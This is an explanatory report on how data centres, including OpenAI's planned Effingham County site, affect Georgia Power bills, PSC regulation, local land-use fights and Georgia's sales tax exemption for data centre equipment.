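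Commissioner Peter Hubbard also asked staff to object, and called the contract "a big, risky bet." On August 13, Tom Bond, the PSC's director of utilities, told the commissioners that staff would object unless the company changed some terms. The objection would have been the first under the rule, according to Kann's *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (2026). Later that day Georgia Power agreed to move the deadline from August 14 to August 26. Durand pointed out that the new deadline fell a day before the commission's next energy committee meeting, according to The Current GA's *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract* (2026).

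On August 26, staff and Georgia Power sent the commission a joint letter with new promises. Staff dropped their objection, and the contract took effect without a vote. The company filed the signed version the next day, again entirely redacted. Georgia Power's *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026) cites a nondisclosure agreement and competitive information in the contract as the reasons for the redaction.

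### What $15 a month means

The promise that drew the most attention was $15 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill from 2029 through 2031, up from the $8.50 the company had promised in December 2025. Typical here means using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, although many households use far more in summer.

The $15 offsets other changes to base rates. If other costs would add $25 a month to a household's base charges in 2029, the full offset would limit the increase to $10. If other costs added only $5, base charges would fall by $10. Fuel and storm charges could also raise the total bill. Georgia Power often calls the $15 "savings," which is misleading if people take it to mean that their bills will be lower than they are now.

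Georgia Power derives the figure from the revenue it expects from large customers. In December, Georgia Power promised that this revenue would provide at least $556 million a year in benefits. The August figure is about $950 million a year, or $2.847 billion over three years, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. Households don't get all of it. If all 2.8 million of the company's customers saved $15 a month, the total would be about $504 million a year, so much of the rest presumably goes to businesses and other customers who use more power.

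The promise works through the rate case due in 2028, in which Georgia Power must assume at least an agreed amount of revenue from large customers. This reduces what it can ask everyone else to pay. If data centers bring in less than that amount, the company should have to absorb the shortfall until regulators next change the rates, which puts some of the risk of a bad forecast on shareholders.

But the increase to $15 applies only if Georgia Power wins approval for enough large contracts, including OpenAI's, to use the supply that the PSC approved in December 2025. A company release that tED magazine republished attributes the $15 to projects already announced plus "projected future growth." Without those contracts, the promised amount presumably falls back to $8.50. The promise also ends in 2031, while customers could be paying for the new plants for decades after that.

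The estimate also depends on how much of the new plants' cost Georgia Power assigns to data centers, which the August letter did not explain. Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy called that calculation one of the main unanswered questions, according to Winckler's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*.

### What happens if a data center leaves

Georgia Power also promised not to ask households or most businesses to cover certain losses if a data center ends its contract early. The promise covers all contracts that large data centers sign under the 2025 rule, including earlier ones. The joint letter, from the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), defines the loss roughly as follows:

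*loss = forecast cost of serving all large data centers − their total revenue − exit payments − savings from reusing or reselling the power − other net benefits from data centers*

For example, if one data center leaves and the group's revenue falls $1 billion short of its forecast cost, Georgia Power might collect $600 million in exit payments and recoup $300 million by selling the power to someone else. It could not ask households for the remaining $100 million. The commissioners would decide whether the company could recover it, possibly from other data centers.

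This is much stronger than a general promise of fairness, but it leaves some gaps. The formula uses the forecast cost of serving data centers, so it doesn't clearly cover plants that run over budget. It also adds all the data centers together, so surpluses from some can cover losses from others. Households would avoid a direct charge in that case, but could lose part of the benefit they expected. The promise covers only the original contract term, and either side can ask to revise the agreement if a change in the law seriously harms it.

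Commissioners from both parties supported the result. Shaw called the protections among the strongest in the country, and Alicia Johnson, the Democrat whose district includes Effingham County, said the agreement had "appropriate safeguards," according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). Johnson had demanded more scrutiny two weeks earlier. Hubbard welcomed the added guarantee but noted that enforcing it would take three votes on the commission.

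Outside groups were more cautious. Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch said the letter was "full of 'ifs'" that could still let costs reach other customers. Georgia Conservation Voters thought the deal might be the most advanced data center regulation in the country, but only if future commissioners enforced it in the 2028 rate case and long-range plan, according to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026).

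Georgia Power had defended the contract before the changes, saying it already had strong financial safeguards. Afterward, a spokesman described the promise on early exits as strengthening the company's existing pledge. The company also agreed to publish a summary of each large contract and a report on its data center customers twice a year. These could help outsiders judge whether the pledge is working, if they contain enough detail.

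The negotiations partly support both sides. Staff used the 2025 rule to win better terms, as the rule's supporters had said they could. But staff had already approved six contracts without the new promise on early exits, while Georgia Power and Republican commissioners were calling the existing protections sufficient.

After Democrats won control of the commission in November, Womack told investors that the rate freeze and the benefits from growth gave the company "a strong platform to stand on," according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator* (2026).

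### Local taxes and public services

Supporters also argue that data centers help the places where they are built. Shaw says they can turn land that produces little tax revenue into property worth billions of dollars, and that local governments have used the added tax revenue for schools and water systems. He cites a University of Georgia analysis that credits data center construction with tens of thousands of jobs.

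Data centers also need little from local government in return. They bring almost no traffic and generate few 911 calls, according to Burnett (2026), in *In Georgia data center debate, the real issue*. Burnett is a Republican and former Alpharetta city councilman who has worked for data center companies. He adds that power and telecommunications companies pay local franchise fees. Yet he thinks Georgia Power gives data centers unfairly low rates and that the largest technology companies don't need state tax subsidies.

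The property taxes a data center pays could be worth more to a household in the same county than a few extra dollars on its power bill. But Georgia Power spreads the cost of its plants across customers throughout the state, and most of them live in places where that data center pays no property tax.

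## What has raised Georgia Power bills, and what data centers may add

Georgia Power bills rose sharply after 2022, but data centers explain little or none of the increase. Most of it came from fuel, two nuclear reactors and a rate plan that predates the data center boom. Data centers could affect bills much more from 2029, when base rates can start to include the cost of nearly 10 gigawatts (10,000 MW) of new supply. The PSC staff's estimate of $20 a month and Georgia Power's promise of $8.50 measure different things, and most of the numbers needed to combine them are secret.

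### The six rate increases

Together, the six increases added $43 a month to the average household's bill, according to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026). All six took effect between January 2023 and January 2025, though people often describe them as six increases in three years. The amounts below come from news reports, some of which used Georgia Power's estimates.

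| Took effect | Added to a typical monthly bill | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | About $4 | Base rates: first step of the 2022 rate plan |
| June 2023 | About $16 | Coal, gas and nuclear fuel |
| Summer 2023 | About $5 | Plant Vogtle Unit 3 |
| January 2024 | About $3 (a remainder, explained below) | Base rates: second step |
| May 2024 | About $9 | Plant Vogtle Unit 4 |
| January 2025 | $5.48 to $5.84 | Base rates: third step |

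The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported the increases of January and June 2023. The Vogtle figures come from GPB (2023), Georgia's public broadcaster, and the $9 for Unit 4 was forecast before that reactor opened. For January 2025, Georgia Recorder's *Georgia Power bills set to rise again Jan. 1* (2024) gives $5.48, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, using Georgia Power's worksheets, gives $5.84. Base rates also rose in January 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Feel like your Georgia Power bill is high this summer* (2025). The $3 for that month is the $43 minus the other five increases, so any errors in them affect it too.

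On these figures, fuel accounts for about $16 of the $43, Vogtle for $14 and base rates for $13. None of the six increases covered storm damage, which customers began paying for separately in 2026.

The largest increase was to repay Georgia Power for fuel it had already bought. Tim Echols, then a commissioner, described the fuel and Vogtle charges as "a delayed reaction to things that have already happened," according to Axios' *Why Georgia Power power bills are rising* (2023). This kind of fuel charge ends when customers have repaid the debt, but the Vogtle charges will stay in rates much longer. Under a settlement reached in August 2023, customers pay for up to $7.6 billion of the project, and Georgia Power and its shareholders cover any costs above that.

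Critics sometimes overstate the total increase. PowerLines' *Georgia Elects Two New Public Service Commissioners* (2025) puts it at 33%, or about $500 a year. That fits the other figures, since the average bill was $165 before the last increase and so must have been about $128 at the end of 2022. Durand gives 40%, including 25% in May 2024 alone. A 25% increase would have added almost $40 to the average bill in one month, nearly as much as all six increases combined, so she may be measuring only part of the bill.

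### What can be traced to data centers

Only the January 2025 increase has a visible connection to the growth in large customers, and that growth made it smaller. Georgia Power collected an additional $306 million a year from its customers. That was $97 million less than it had originally expected, because its revised forecasts included a rapidly growing industrial customer base. If households shared that reduction in proportion, it saved them a little under $2 a month. This only modestly supports Georgia Power's argument, because not all of those industrial customers were data centers and the saving came from a forecast of growth.

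The January 2025 increase may also include some data center costs. In April 2024 the commissioners approved an updated plan that included purchases of 750 MW from Mississippi Power, another Southern Company utility, and 230 MW from the Santa Rosa plant. Newsome and colleagues describe both as supply for new large-load customers. Brandon Marzo, a lawyer for Georgia Power, told the commissioners that the increase followed from both the 2022 rate plan and the plans they had revised in 2024. The Georgia Recorder's account of his remarks does not include how much came from each.

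So data centers could account for at most part of the last $6 or so, unless large customers pay too little toward fuel, which is still disputed. The other increases paid for Vogtle, repaid old fuel costs or came from a 2022 plan that Georgia Power drew up before it expected significant data center growth. Households angry about the $43 increase had much more reason to blame the commissioners who approved it than to blame data centers.

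### The freeze postponed some costs

Georgia Power was due to file its next rate case by July 1, 2025. According to the Georgia Public Service Commission, the company offered to skip the filing because of economic and regulatory uncertainty. It agreed with the commission's staff to keep base rates unchanged through 2028.

The freeze probably spared customers an increase, at least for a while. Georgia Power forecast that its revenue would fall $2.588 billion short over the three years, according to Tom Bond and Steven Roetger (2025), who testified on the freeze for the PSC's staff. That averages about $860 million a year, more than a tenth of the $7.5 billion that base rates had to cover in 2024. Staff would have disputed the forecast in a full case, so the true saving is unknown.

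The company is covering part of this gap with tax credits. It is also writing off several older plants more slowly, which lowers its yearly expenses but leaves more of the plants' cost for later. In years when its return on equity is below 10.5%, it can also postpone some depreciation on newer plants that are not yet in its rates. Customers might have to pay those postponed costs after 2028.

Most of the postponed depreciation is on plants for large-load customers, according to Bond and Roetger. In the 2028 rate case, the commissioners can decide whether data centers or all customers should pay for it. The freeze kept these costs out of household bills before the 2026 election, but households may still have to pay them later.

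Bond and Roetger also argued for waiting because by 2028 the commissioners could judge data center growth by what had happened instead of by forecasts. This is a sensible argument about rates, but it did not help with the decision to build new supply, which the commissioners approved seven months later, based mostly on forecasts.

Bills can also rise while rates stay the same. July 2025, when the commissioners approved the freeze, was one of the hottest months on record in parts of Georgia, so households used more power for air conditioning.

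The June 2026 reduction was small by comparison. Georgia Power had estimated that its fuel and storm cases would lower a typical bill by $1.32 a month, and the settlement raised that reduction to $4.03, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission. Part of the difference came from collecting storm costs over 67 months, so households pay less each month but for longer. The parties also moved $29 million of storm spending into the account for the company's plants and equipment, which customers pay for through base rates. The settlement cut only $13 million from the fuel costs Georgia Power had asked to recover.

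After that reduction, a typical household using the same amount of power still paid about $39 a month more than at the end of 2022.

### What the commissioners approved in December 2025

On December 19, 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission voted 5–0 to certify all 9,886 MW that Georgia Power had requested, according to its *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*.

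The term "new supply" is loose, because it includes about 2,100 MW from existing gas plants, 930 MW of which Georgia Power was already buying under an earlier contract. It also includes about 3,700 MW of batteries, which store electricity for hours of high demand but do not generate any. *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes about two-thirds of the package as gas, but the gas projects listed in the order make up 59%.

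About 80% of the supply is for data centers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), but they are not the only reason for it. Georgia Power also expected its existing and planned capacity to fall by about 2,000 MW between 2030 and 2031, and it would have to replace some of that even if no more data centers came.

Staff and the company disagreed mainly about how many data centers would come. Newsome and colleagues compared three forecasts for the winter of 2031, including two from staff. One staff forecast counted only large-load customers that had signed contracts by October 2025, and the other allowed for some additional growth.

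| Winter 2031, in MW | Georgia Power | Staff: signed contracts only | Staff: some additional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest demand | 25,065 | 20,559 | 22,323 |
| Capacity needed, with a reserve | 31,365 | 25,421 | 27,602 |
| Capacity already existing or planned | 22,500 | 22,635 | 22,635 |
| Shortfall | 8,865 | 2,786 | 4,967 |
| Amount requested or recommended | 9,886 | 3,125 | 5,091 |

More than nine-tenths of the difference between Georgia Power's estimate of the shortfall and staff's contracts-only figure comes from their different estimates of demand. Most of the rest comes from the reserve, the extra capacity a utility keeps for breakdowns and extreme weather. Georgia Power wanted a winter reserve of 26%. Staff wanted 24.5%, partly because data centers, unlike homes with electric heating, do not use more electricity when it gets cold.

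Staff had reason to doubt Georgia Power's forecast because the company had gradually lowered its near-term predictions since 2023, as data centers arrived more slowly than expected. Georgia Power replied that the growth was already happening and that it had signed contracts for nearly 2,000 MW in six months, according to Now Habersham's *Georgia Power’s data center-driven energy expansion plan faces final hearings*. Staff may already have counted some of those contracts.

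The company's forecast has since come to look more plausible. The OpenAI contract alone covers 3,200 MW, compared with a gap of about 4,500 MW between the company's demand forecast and staff's contracts-only forecast. But OpenAI's site will not reach full size until 2032, and a signed contract commits a customer to pay without showing how much electricity it will use.

### How late the commissioners could change course

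The commissioners also defended the approval by saying they could reverse it. If Georgia Power did not sign enough contracts, the commissioners would have "ample time to alter or reverse certification," according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). Jason Shaw said that data centers, or if necessary Georgia Power itself, would pay for the new supply.

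The construction schedule makes this less reassuring. Projects and purchases totaling about 3,100 MW, nearly a third of the package, are due to start before the end of 2028. The gas units at Plants Bowen and Wansley are due in November 2029, so Georgia Power will have spent heavily on them by the time the commissioners decide the next rate case. Canceling a project can save most of its cost early on but very little once it is nearly finished.

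Cost overruns pose a similar problem. Under the order, Georgia Power cannot ask for a higher approved cost until six months before a plant is due to open. Robert Trokey, who directs the PSC's electric unit, testified that the wait would let commissioners see how much data center demand had appeared before they decided. It would, but by then they could do little except decide who pays for the overrun.

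Overruns are a real possibility. In November 2025 only one of Georgia Power's battery projects was operating, and it had opened a year late. Newsome and colleagues also thought the new gas plants looked expensive compared with similar plants in Georgia and Kentucky. Georgia Power had asked for competing bids, but no company outside the Southern Company group had offered to build a new plant of this type.

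### Staff's $20 and Georgia Power's $8.50

Staff reached their estimate with a simple division. They calculated that the new supply would cost $3.4 billion a year by 2031 and spread that across all the electricity Georgia Power expected to sell:

*$3.4 billion ÷ 165.7 million megawatt-hours ≈ $20 per megawatt-hour*

A typical household uses one megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) a month, so its share is about $20 a month. This estimate depends on two strong assumptions: that every customer pays the same amount per kilowatt-hour, and that all the forecast data centers arrive and help pay. If sales fell 30 million megawatt-hours short and costs stayed the same, the household's share would be about $25.

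Staff also left out the cost of the high-voltage lines needed for new large customers, which would raise the figure. But they did not subtract what data centers would pay toward Georgia Power's existing plants and lines, so $20 is an estimate of the added cost of supply, not a forecast of bill increases.

Georgia Power's *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025) describes the $8.50 a month, or $102 a year, as "estimated savings," but this is only the revenue from large-load customers that remains after subtracting the costs the company assigned to them. Georgia Power has since raised the monthly figure to $15, with conditions.

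| | Staff's $20 | Georgia Power's $8.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Cost of all the new supply | Large-load revenue minus the costs assigned to those customers |
| Data centers' contribution to existing plants and lines | Not subtracted | Part of the revenue |
| Lines for new large customers | Left out | Treatment not public |
| Fuel burned in power plants | Left out | Fuel revenue left out |
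| Period | 2031 | 2029 through 2031 |

Both figures could be accurate. Even if the new supply costs $20 per megawatt-hour, data centers could pay enough to leave households better off than they would have been without them. Neither figure shows what a household's total bill will be, which is what most households care about.

Higher fuel costs could offset part of the $8.50 a month that Georgia Power has promised customers. Staff expect data centers to raise fuel costs in 2028, which would add roughly $2 to $5 a month to a bill of about $175. If the effect continued into 2029, it would cancel between a quarter and three-fifths of the promised amount.

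Other spending may affect bills by more than either estimate. Georgia Power's construction plan for 2025 through 2027 would nearly double the value of the investments on which the company earns a return, according to Newsome and colleagues. They expected the 2028 rate case to add billions of dollars to what customers pay each year. Only part of that spending is for data centers, so bills could rise in 2029 even if data centers paid all the costs they create.

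### How a small forecasting error could erase the benefit

An invented example shows why the two sides care so much about forecasts. Suppose new plants for data centers cost $2.0 billion a year, and a utility expects data centers to pay $2.3 billion. If the $0.3 billion surplus goes to 2.5 million households, each saves $120 a year, or $10 a month.

Now suppose only 80% of the revenue arrives. Data centers pay $1.84 billion, the plants still cost $2.0 billion, and the $0.16 billion shortfall costs each household about $5.30 a month. The utility breaks even when data centers pay about 87% of the forecast:

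*break-even share = $2.0 billion ÷ $2.3 billion ≈ 87%*

| Invented case | Surplus or shortfall | Effect per household if households take all of it | If they take half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the revenue arrives | $0.30 billion surplus | Saves $10.00 a month | Saves $5.00 |
| 87% of the revenue arrives | About zero | About zero | About zero |
| 80% of the revenue arrives | $0.16 billion shortfall | Costs $5.33 a month | Costs $2.67 |
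| All the revenue arrives, but plants cost 10% more | $0.10 billion surplus | Saves $3.33 a month | Saves $1.67 |

A cost overrun hurts households as much as missing revenue does. If the plants go 10% over budget, households lose two-thirds of their benefit, and at 15% they lose all of it, even if every data center pays what the utility expected.

The effect on households also depends on how surpluses and shortfalls are split among households, businesses and industry. If households take half of any surplus or shortfall, their gains and losses both shrink by half, but the break-even point stays the same. If the commissioners gave households a third of a surplus but two-thirds of a shortfall, households would save $3.33 a month in the good case and lose about $3.60 in the bad one. The utility could report the same total benefit under either split, even though households would do much worse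 under the second.

The example leaves out Georgia's protections, such as minimum bills and Georgia Power's revenue commitment for 2029 through 2031, so it is a better guide to the risk after that commitment ends.

### What studies elsewhere can add

E3's review and the Georgia Tech working paper do not settle what will happen in Georgia, because most research of this kind covers earlier data centers, which were usually much smaller than those now planned there.

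Comparing average electricity prices can also lead researchers to conclude that a data center has made power cheaper for everyone when no household's rate has changed. Suppose households pay 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and a new data center pays 8 cents. If the data center uses as much power as the households combined, the average price falls from 16 cents to 12.

E3 avoided this problem in its Amazon study by comparing each site's payments with the cost of serving it, but independent researchers cannot do the same in Georgia because the contracts are secret.

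### The figures that would settle the dispute

The most important missing figures are the revenue and costs behind the $8.50. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Stipulation* includes a table of the minimum revenue that Georgia Power must assume from large-load customers in 2029, 2030 and 2031, but the amounts are blank in the public copy. The forecast behind the table covers prospective customers as well as those with contracts. Staff's public testimony also omits the cost of each project. Publishing yearly totals for all data centers would let outsiders check the arithmetic without revealing what any one customer pays.

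In the 2025 planning case, *Direct Testimony of Robert R. Stephens* asked for estimates of how the plan would affect bills for each class of customer, because Georgia Power had given only a company-wide average. An average can hide a large shift in costs between industry and households.

Some of this information should appear in 2028. Under the freeze agreement, Georgia Power must file a cost-of-service study, which divides a utility's costs among its customer classes, with its next rate case. The study must include the company's proposal for dividing the cost of the new supply for large loads. The method will probably be controversial, since dividing costs by total electricity use can give very different results from dividing them by use in the busiest hours. The study would be most useful if Georgia Power showed the results under several methods.

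In the 2026 fuel case, the Georgia Public Service Commission's staff also recommended that Georgia Power report its hourly fuel costs and how much of large customers' payments it credits to fuel. With those figures, the staff could check whether a data center covers the cost of the fuel burned to serve it. The commissioners agreed to hold a separate hearing on these credits, due to conclude by December 2026.

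That hearing may not lower total bills right away. If the commissioners move revenue from base rates to fuel, most households' fuel charges would fall, but Georgia Power could record the missing base-rate revenue as a debt and ask customers to repay it after 2028. Staff and outside groups could then argue that only large customers should repay it. Until the commissioners decide, it would be unclear whether lower fuel charges had saved households money.

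Even with a complete set of bills, measuring the effect of data centers would require estimating what Georgia Power would have built and charged without them. Staff could run the company's planning model with no new data centers, with only those under contract, and with the full forecast, then compare household bills in each case. They have done something similar for fuel costs. After 2029, they could replace the forecasts with actual demand, revenue and construction costs.

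## Objections beyond power bills, and how far the parties agree

Many Georgians would probably object to data centers even if their power bills never rose. They also complain about land, water, noise, air pollution, secret deals and tax breaks, and some distrust the AI companies themselves. Teirstein and Yoder report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that political scientists and organizers see similar local grievances across the country, with no single ideology behind them.

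Polls only partly support opponents' frequent claim that hostility to data centers has nothing to do with party. In *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future* (Bluestein, 2026), Amy Sharma of the advocacy group Science for Georgia says, "Georgians hate it, across political parties, across socio-economic status."

### Land, water, noise and air

Data centers take up a lot of land, and much of Georgia's open land is farmland. Microsoft is building one in Union City, near Atlanta, that covers 136 acres, and a site in Dalton covers 175.

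Data centers also need high-voltage lines, which can cross the property of people who live miles away. If an owner refuses to sell, Georgia law lets an electric utility take land for a line through the courts, as long as it pays compensation. A farmer can therefore lose part of a field to a line that serves a data center in another county, where he has no vote. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution series that includes Hansen's article reported in May 2026 that some residents could lose their land, a loss that Georgia Power's promises about bills don't address.

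How much water a data center uses depends on its cooling system. Some systems evaporate large amounts of water to carry heat away. Others recirculate the same water but usually need more electricity, so saving water may increase the demand for power. Residents often can't find out how much water or electricity a data center uses. In 2026 the legislature considered making companies disclose both, but the proposal failed, according to Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature*.

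Data center noise comes mostly from cooling equipment, which runs all night. At a meeting in September 2026, Bulloch County commissioner Nick Newkirk put a loudspeaker at the front of the room and measured 60 decibels at the back, about as loud as a conversation. He had measured similar levels near Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). Constant noise at that level could be hard to sleep through.

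Complaints about air quality concern both backup generators, which usually burn diesel, and power plants that companies build beside their data centers. In July 2026 the AJC reported that groups had accused Georgia's first such "pop-up" plant of breaking the rules.

Some of the anger is aimed at the companies. Teirstein and Yoder cite a survey in which only 7% of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions that affect their lives. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch told them that hardly anyone can name the head of Exxon Mobil, but people know the leaders of the big technology companies and often see them as villains. This distrust probably makes it harder for a company to win people over with promises about noise or water.

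### A secret deal in Effingham County

Residents of Effingham County, a heavily Republican area outside Savannah, have fought OpenAI's $20 billion data center partly because of how officials handled it. *OpenAI in Georgia* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that local governments and development authorities worked on the deal under non-disclosure agreements. The region was already growing so fast that water, electricity, labor and cheap land were in short supply. Mike Melton, a county resident, called it "the last place on Earth" anyone would expect a data center.

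The site's zoning already allowed data centers, so the county did not have to review the project in public before the deal was done. OpenAI's plan became public less than 36 hours before an open house in July, according to *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026).

Opponents have since filed three lawsuits, one of which alleges conspiracy and racketeering. Their write-in candidate received almost 1,000 votes in November. At county meetings they asked for stricter rules, a public vote on each new data center and possibly a pause, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Faces Calls for Stricter Data Center Rules* (2026). The newspaper has also covered resignations from the county's planning board and worries about noise and property values in a neighborhood near the site.

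The county commissioners still approved a preliminary site plan for the project on November 17, while opponents shouted "shame, shame," according to Van Brimmer (2026), in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*. Barbara Crowder, 89, told them that approving it was "a big sin." The commissioners postponed until January a decision on a data center pause, saying they needed to consult the county's towns and refine the legal language. They also considered a zoning change that would require a public review of each future data center, with a vote due on December 3.

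Opponents won some design changes. OpenAI agreed to extend a 20-foot earth bank and a strip of trees and plants to block sound. The project still needs one more review, and construction is due to start in early 2027. The pause and the zoning change would apply only to later projects, so OpenAI can build even if commissioners adopt both.

The company is also paying for free lunches for every student in the school district, and its property tax agreement could let the county reduce or eliminate taxes on owner-occupied homes. Roger Burdette, the commissioner whose district includes the site, told the crowd that he often hears from people who support the project. Nobody has published a poll of the county, so it is hard to know whether the people at the meeting speak for most residents.

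### Other counties said no, or not yet

In August 2026, commissioners in Coweta County, a Republican area southwest of Atlanta, unanimously rejected a data center called Project Oak. The developer owned, or had an interest in, land that the county had zoned in 2024 for offices and warehouses of up to 2.1 million square feet. The developer wanted permission to build a data center there instead, larger than those limits allowed.

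Jeff Fisher, who voted against the Project Oak data center, had voted for two others in the county, Project Sail and Project Peach. *Fisher Explains Vote Against Project Oak Data Center* (White-Stevens, 2026) reports that he had listened to the developer and nearby residents and "wasn't convinced" that the county should change conditions it had set only two years earlier. He said he still supported economic development. A count of local rejections would therefore misrepresent his overall position on data centers.

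In Bulloch County, another Republican area near Savannah, commissioners rejected a permanent ban 4–3 on September 1, with the chairman breaking the tie, but kept a temporary pause through December 31. The pause covers only land outside city limits. Two weeks before the vote, the council in Statesboro, the county seat, had approved a rezoning for a data center while protesters chanted "Vote them out!", according to the Statesboro Herald's *‘Vote them out’* (2026). A developer blocked by a county pause may therefore be able to build inside a city a few miles away.

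Local governments in Democratic areas have not followed a simple pattern either. Douglas County, west of Atlanta, already has several data centers but denied a permit for another in July, according to WSB-TV's *Permit denied for new data center proposed near I-20 in Douglas County* (2026). In June the commissioners in DeKalb County, which is heavily Democratic, unanimously voted down a set of data center rules. The draft would have kept data centers at least 750 feet from homes, up from 500 in an earlier version, according to *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (Williams, 2026). The reason for the vote was unclear, and it may not have been a vote for data centers, since some opponents dislike rules that spell out how to build one.

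Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, defends data centers as important to the economy and national defense. He blames misinformation for their bad reputation and says "we're not trying to force them where people don't want them." The Georgia Chamber of Commerce has started looking for communities that want them. This could avoid some zoning fights, but a county's consent doesn't cover people elsewhere who live along the new power lines or pay for the tax breaks.

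### The sales tax exemption

Even people who live far from any data center object to Georgia's sales tax exemption for data centers. Qualifying companies pay no state or local sales tax on the equipment they buy, and an AI data center may hold billions of dollars' worth.

The exemption cost the state $474.2 million in 2025 and will cost $866.7 million in 2030, according to the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408 (LC 59 0253)* (2026). Those figures leave out local sales taxes, which average 3.49% on top of the state's 4%. With local taxes included, the total for the year to June 2026 would be about $1 billion.

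Critics usually quote a much higher number. Tamieka Atkins puts the cost at $2.5 billion in a single fiscal year and argues that the money could have gone to health care, transit or housing (*Tax breaks for Big Tech come at a steep cost to Georgians*, 2026). Inside Climate News attributes the same figure to state estimates and says it covers both state and local taxes. It is hard to reconcile with the lower total, so $2.5 billion is best treated as the top of a wide range. The University of Georgia's 70% estimate implies that most of the industry would have come anyway, so even the lower total is a lot to spend on it.

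Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that criticizes business subsidies, estimated that school districts will lose roughly $300 million this year, according to Jacobson. Among individual districts, it put Gwinnett County's loss at $35.5 million and Newton County's at $3.6 million. It also estimated the loss of local sales taxes at $645 million, including the tax that districts collect for school construction.

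The $645 million can't be for school construction alone unless data centers buy far more than the state expects. The school construction tax is one cent on the dollar, and the fiscal note projects that data centers will buy $19 billion of equipment in 2027, which would yield about $190 million. The estimates also don't show how much schools gain from property taxes on data centers. Cobb County's district would lose about $18 million by Good Jobs First's count, but a spokesperson said the district had "not seen impacts on our schools from data centers." But local authorities sometimes waive property taxes too, and a 2026 state law limits how much districts can collect from those taxes.

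Lawmakers have repeatedly tried to pause or end the exemption.

| Year | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | House Bill 1192: pause it for two years | Legislature passed it; Kemp vetoed it |
| 2026 | Senate Bill 408: end it on January 1, 2027, five years early | No Senate vote |
| 2026 | Senate Bill 410: end it for new projects | Senate passed it; House did not |
| 2026 | Senate Bill 436: issue no new certificates for a year | Did not pass |

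Kemp vetoed the 2024 bill after heavy lobbying, saying that companies had already invested based on the exemption, according to AJC (2026) and ABC News' *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks*. To address that objection, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 410* would have let companies that already had exemption certificates keep using them.

Republicans blocked these attempts, but they also led the most successful one, Senate Bill 410. All 17 of its sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and it passed the Senate with 32 votes. Matt Brass, who chairs the Senate Rules Committee, had voted to create the exemption in 2018 but now saw no reason to offer incentives for something so divisive. He said companies were still welcome, but "You're just gonna pay, just like everyone else," according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces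 States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*.

The House, which Republicans also controlled, then repealed several other tax breaks to pay for an income tax cut but kept the one for data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push*. Under current law, the exemption lasts until the end of 2031.

Senate Bill 408, which would have ended the data center tax exemption early, would have raised only $47 million to $67 million in its first fiscal year. Georgia has another exemption for companies that spend more than $15 million on computer equipment, and the fiscal note estimates that 82.4% of data center purchases would qualify for that one instead. The computer equipment exemption expires at the end of 2028, so the gain would have risen to between $613 million and $875 million by fiscal 2031. The lower figure in each range assumes that 30%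 of the activity would not happen without the tax break.

A November 2026 state audit found that the computer equipment tax exemption costs Georgia twice what it returns and could lose the state $1.5 billion by 2035 (Tagami, 2026, *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia*). If lawmakers renew the computer equipment exemption after 2028, ending the data center exemption would achieve much less than most people expect.

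### Whether data centers stand in for the cost of living

Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters thinks this hostility mostly reflects worry about affordability. Voters see billionaires getting richer and the stock market doing well, she told Hansen, but "somehow they're still struggling to make ends meet and pay their bills." Dana Fisher, who studies activism at American University, told Teirstein and Yoder that the Iran War had pushed up prices, so people were very aware that new infrastructure could make their energy more expensive.

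If McCorkle is right, people who worry about costs should be much more opposed to data centers than people who don't. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which reports a national survey from March 2026, provides a rough test. Among adults who worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who did not. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment, with opposition at 78% among people who worried about it and 52% among those who did not.

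Democrats tend to worry more about the environment, so party loyalty could explain some of that 26-point gap. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because Democrats and Republicans differed by only 12 points in the same survey.

In April, Gallup also asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned data centers' heavy use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including higher utility bills. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining objections were about AI itself.

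Opponents of data centers in Georgia mainly cited the environment, the quality of life of people living nearby, and water and electricity use (Donastorg 2026, *Georgians want government to regulate AI*). Those who cited electricity use may have been thinking of bills, blackouts or pollution from power plants.

In July 2026, AARP asked Georgia voters aged 50 and over whether they were concerned that data centers could raise utility prices, and 75% said they were. This partly supports McCorkle, but it is much easier to agree with a worry than to volunteer it, and AARP did not ask whether bills were the main reason anyone opposed data centers.

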